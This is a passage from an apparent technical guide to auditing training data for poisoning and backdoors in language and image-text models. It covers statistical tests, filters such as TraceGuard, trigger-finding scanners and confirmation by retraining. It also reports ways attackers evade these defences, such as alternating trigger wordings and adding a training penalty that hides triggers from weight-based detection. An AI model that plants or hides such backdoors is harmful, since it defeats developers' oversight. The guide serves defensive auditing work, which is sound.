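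The audit selects individual documents with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times *q*/*m*, where *q* is the chosen false discovery rate. Every document with that p-value or a smaller one goes on the list.

The table shows results for collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents. Half of each collection came from the training set. The test of the whole collection used a cut-off of 0.05, and the selection of documents used a false discovery rate of 10%.

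| Documents and training stage | Collections detected | Training documents identified |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text, fine-tuning | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning | 100% | about 75% |

An auditor can therefore have strong evidence that a collection contains training documents and still be unable to identify most of them. The collection itself is also difficult to detect when few of its documents are from the training set. For the synthetic text, the detection rate fell to between 9% and 26% when 10% of the documents were from the training set. Poison that makes up 0.025% of a corpus would be much harder to detect with this kind of test.

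The error guarantees require calibration documents that resemble the clean documents under test. More precisely, swapping scores between the two groups must not change their joint distribution. Niu and colleagues prove that if the real joint distribution is within a total variation distance *δ* of one that meets this condition, the error rates rise by at most *δ*. In the medical data, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed the false discovery rate above 10% when a tenth of the documents were from the training set. Differences in topic, date or source can have the same effect, so an auditor who borrows this method should calibrate each source separately where possible.

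### Why most flagged documents can be clean

When poison is rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly clean documents. Suppose 250 of the million reviews are poisoned, and a detector that scores each review separately catches 99% of the poisoned ones. The number of false alarms depends on the share of clean reviews it flags.

| False-positive rate | Clean reviews flagged | All reviews flagged | Share that are poisoned |
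|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 10,245 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,247 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 347 | 71% |

At two minutes per review, reading the first list would take about 340 hours and the last about 12. A second check with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would shrink the first list to about 345 reviews if its errors were independent of the first detector's, but two checks on the same text often make the same mistakes.

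Showing that a detector has such a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of clean data. To flag 250 of a million documents at a false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires p-values of at most 250 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Getting p-values that small with the calibration method above takes about 40,000 clean documents.

Tests of features are less affected because they evaluate all the examples that contain a feature together. If the 250 poisoned reviews share a trigger word, the auditor has to find one word among 50,000 instead of 250 reviews among a million, and the word has a *z* of 15.8.

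### TraceGuard, a filter that runs before training

A developer can also remove suspicious examples automatically. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does this for image-text pairs. It uses existing image and text encoders, so the developer doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data first.

The filter calculates six features for each image-text pair. Some compare an example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts. If an attacker has paired many different images with the same target phrase, the poisoned texts will be close together while their images are far apart. Other features measure how often a phrase recurs in the corpus, and whether deleting it makes the text more like those paired with similar images. TraceGuard uses these features to rank the examples in five ways and looks for examples near the top of several rankings.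 It sets the amount to remove from the data, then refines the selection using phrases that the suspicious examples share.

In tests of 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter that caught the most poisoned examples removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean ones. For models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack's success measure was 1% or less in 13 of the 19 configurations.

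Li and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the filter fails. It missed the poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poisoning rates they tried below 5%. For another attack, they tested an attacker who knew the method and alternated between two wordings of the target text. This cut the share of poison caught to 12.7%, although attack success after filtering rose only to 16.5%.

The filter also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source corpora and 20% in a clean mixed-source corpus, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether an attack has occurred. If its average rates held for 250 poisoned examples in a million, it would remove about 54,000 examples, fewer than 0.5% of them poisoned. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss, but the BadCLIP++ results make it doubtful that the filter would catch such rare poison.

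### Planting harmless triggers to measure power

The calculations in earlier sections give the power of a test under ideal conditions. To measure the power of the whole audit, the auditor's colleague can plant harmless triggers in a copy of the data. The colleague invents words that appear nowhere in the corpus and inserts each into a random set of positive reviews, with set sizes such as 10, 20, 40 and 80. The auditor then runs the planned audit without knowing the words.

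With 50,000 words and balanced labels, the test should in theory miss every planted word with 10 carriers and only just detect those with 20. To imitate a trigger that also appears in clean text, the colleague can draw each carrier from the positive reviews with 90% probability and otherwise from the negative ones. The test's expected power is then 12% with 20 carriers and 79% with 40, as calculated earlier, and over 99% with 80.

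A detection rate well below these figures suggests a fault in the pipeline. For example, the tokeniser may split the invented words into common pieces, or a cleaning step may delete them as typos.

The colleague needs to plant enough words at each carrier count for a reliable estimate. If the audit finds all 30 words planted at a given count, the auditor can be 95% confident that its power at that count is at least 90%. To show with the same confidence that power is at least 95%, the audit must find all of 59 planted words. These figures apply only to attacks that resemble the planted ones, so some of the triggers should be phrases, spelling variants or groups of synonyms.

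*Winter Soldier* varied the amount of planted text and found that it still taught the model the secret response when it made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. To test the audit steps that involve a trained model, an auditor could similarly train a separate model on the planted copy, with a harmless target behaviour such as ending each answer with a certain word.

The auditor also needs to measure the audit's false alarms. Running the audit on a copy of the dataset with labels shuffled within each source shows how often chance alone produces a flag. This test won't reveal false alarms from words like "excellent", because shuffling removes their real association with praise. The auditor has to run the same audit on a trusted corpus to measure those.

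### Getting candidate triggers from a trained model

A model already trained on the suspect data may reveal possible triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a language model with the special tokens used to mark the parts of a conversation. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of its poisoned training examples. The scanner searches these fragments for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable, then ranks those strings. It requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

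Some backdoors rarely show up in a model's unprompted outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 such outputs from a model with a backdoor involving an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* scores tokens from the weights alone, so the auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, but the models were small and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. An attacker who controls the training, but not one who only contributes data, can add a penalty to the training objective that hides the trigger from this method without weakening the backdoor.

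The auditor can also test candidate triggers by their effect on the model. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, and clean ones for comparison. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked, while three gradient-based search methods never found it. Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, but an auditor who has the training set can take candidates from there. Testing 24,000 candidates this way requires 3.6 million responses, and the auditor has to know which behaviour to look for.

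A short list of candidates seems to make the association test much more powerful. With ten candidates instead of 50,000 words, the Bonferroni cut-off rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.005, and a trigger needs eight carriers instead of 20 to pass it when the labels are balanced. Microsoft also found that partial or corrupted triggers often activate a backdoor, so the auditor should also search for variants of each candidate, which lengthens the list.

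However, this cut-off is wrong if the candidates come from a model trained on the same data, because training has in effect already searched every word. Suppose a clean, balanced data set has 50,000 words with ten carriers each. By chance, about 49 of these words will appear only in positive reviews. A classifier trained on this data may learn to treat those words as praise, and a search of the model could then return ten of them as candidates. Each has a p-value of about 0.001 in the training data, so all ten would pass the new cut-off even though the data is clean.

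The auditor can avoid the error by keeping the stricter cut-off of 10⁻⁶ and using the candidates only to decide what to read first. Alternatively, the auditor can train a model on a random half of the data and test its candidates on the other half. A trigger then needs about 16 carriers in total to have eight in the test half, which is not much better than 20, and the model must learn the backdoor from half the poison. Inserting a candidate into new prompts, as Hughes and colleagues did, doesn't reuse the training labels, but it shows only that the model responds to the string.

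### Confirming the cause by retraining

Even a strong association doesn't prove that the flagged documents cause the behaviour. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to test this in language models. The researcher selects prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, finds the training documents that might be responsible, and edits or replaces them. The researcher then restarts training from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before those documents appeared in training) and continues through otherwise the same data in the same order. Comparing the new model with the original on the selected prompts shows the effect of the change.

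Starting from a checkpoint saves computing time only if the suspect documents came late in training. If 250 of them are at random positions, the first is likely to appear within the first 1% of the data, so the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.

The simplest change is to delete the suspect documents, but this also removes ordinary text. A more precise method is to replace the trigger in each document with a different ordinary word. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that such small edits may have too little effect to measure, while large deletions can change the model for unrelated reasons, such as altered word frequencies.

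The developer therefore also needs to train a comparison model with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed, preferably from the same sources. Li and colleagues made this comparison for BadCLIP++. Attack success stayed above 87% after random removal but fell to 4.2% when they removed the same number of examples chosen by TraceGuard.

Both versions need several runs because training is noisy. If removing the suspect documents has no effect, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that three models trained without them will all misbehave less than every one of three comparison models. With five of each, the chance is 1 in 252.

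The behaviour may persist even after poisoned documents are removed, because a backdoor can survive if some of the poison remains. TraceGuard detected 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but attack success rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that attack success was 79.0% when they removed only the poison the filter had detected, and 1.6% when they removed all of it.

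An auditor who sees no improvement can instead add the suspect documents to trusted data and train a model on the mixture. If this model acquires the behaviour and a model trained on the trusted data alone does not, the suspect documents are sufficient to cause it. If neither model acquires it, the result is ambiguous, because the auditor may have found too few of the poisoned documents to plant the backdoor.

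### What a negative result permits

If the audit flags nothing, the planted triggers show which attacks it would probably have caught. For example, if it found all 59 planted words that each appeared in 40 reviews, always with the same label, the auditor can report that a real single-word trigger of this kind would have had at least a 95% chance of detection. The report should list the planned features, groups and outcomes, the cut-off, and the measured power at each carrier count. The audit can't rule out triggers that have fewer carriers than the test requires, or that involve phrases or groups the auditor didn't test.

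A negative result is more reassuring when the likely attacks are ones the audit can detect. Suppose there was a 10% chance before the audit that someone had poisoned the reviews, and that the audit has 95% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If every attacker would have used a common single-word trigger, a negative result lowers the probability of poisoning from 10% to 0.6%. If half of attackers would have used a method the audit can't detect, the probability falls only to 5.5%.
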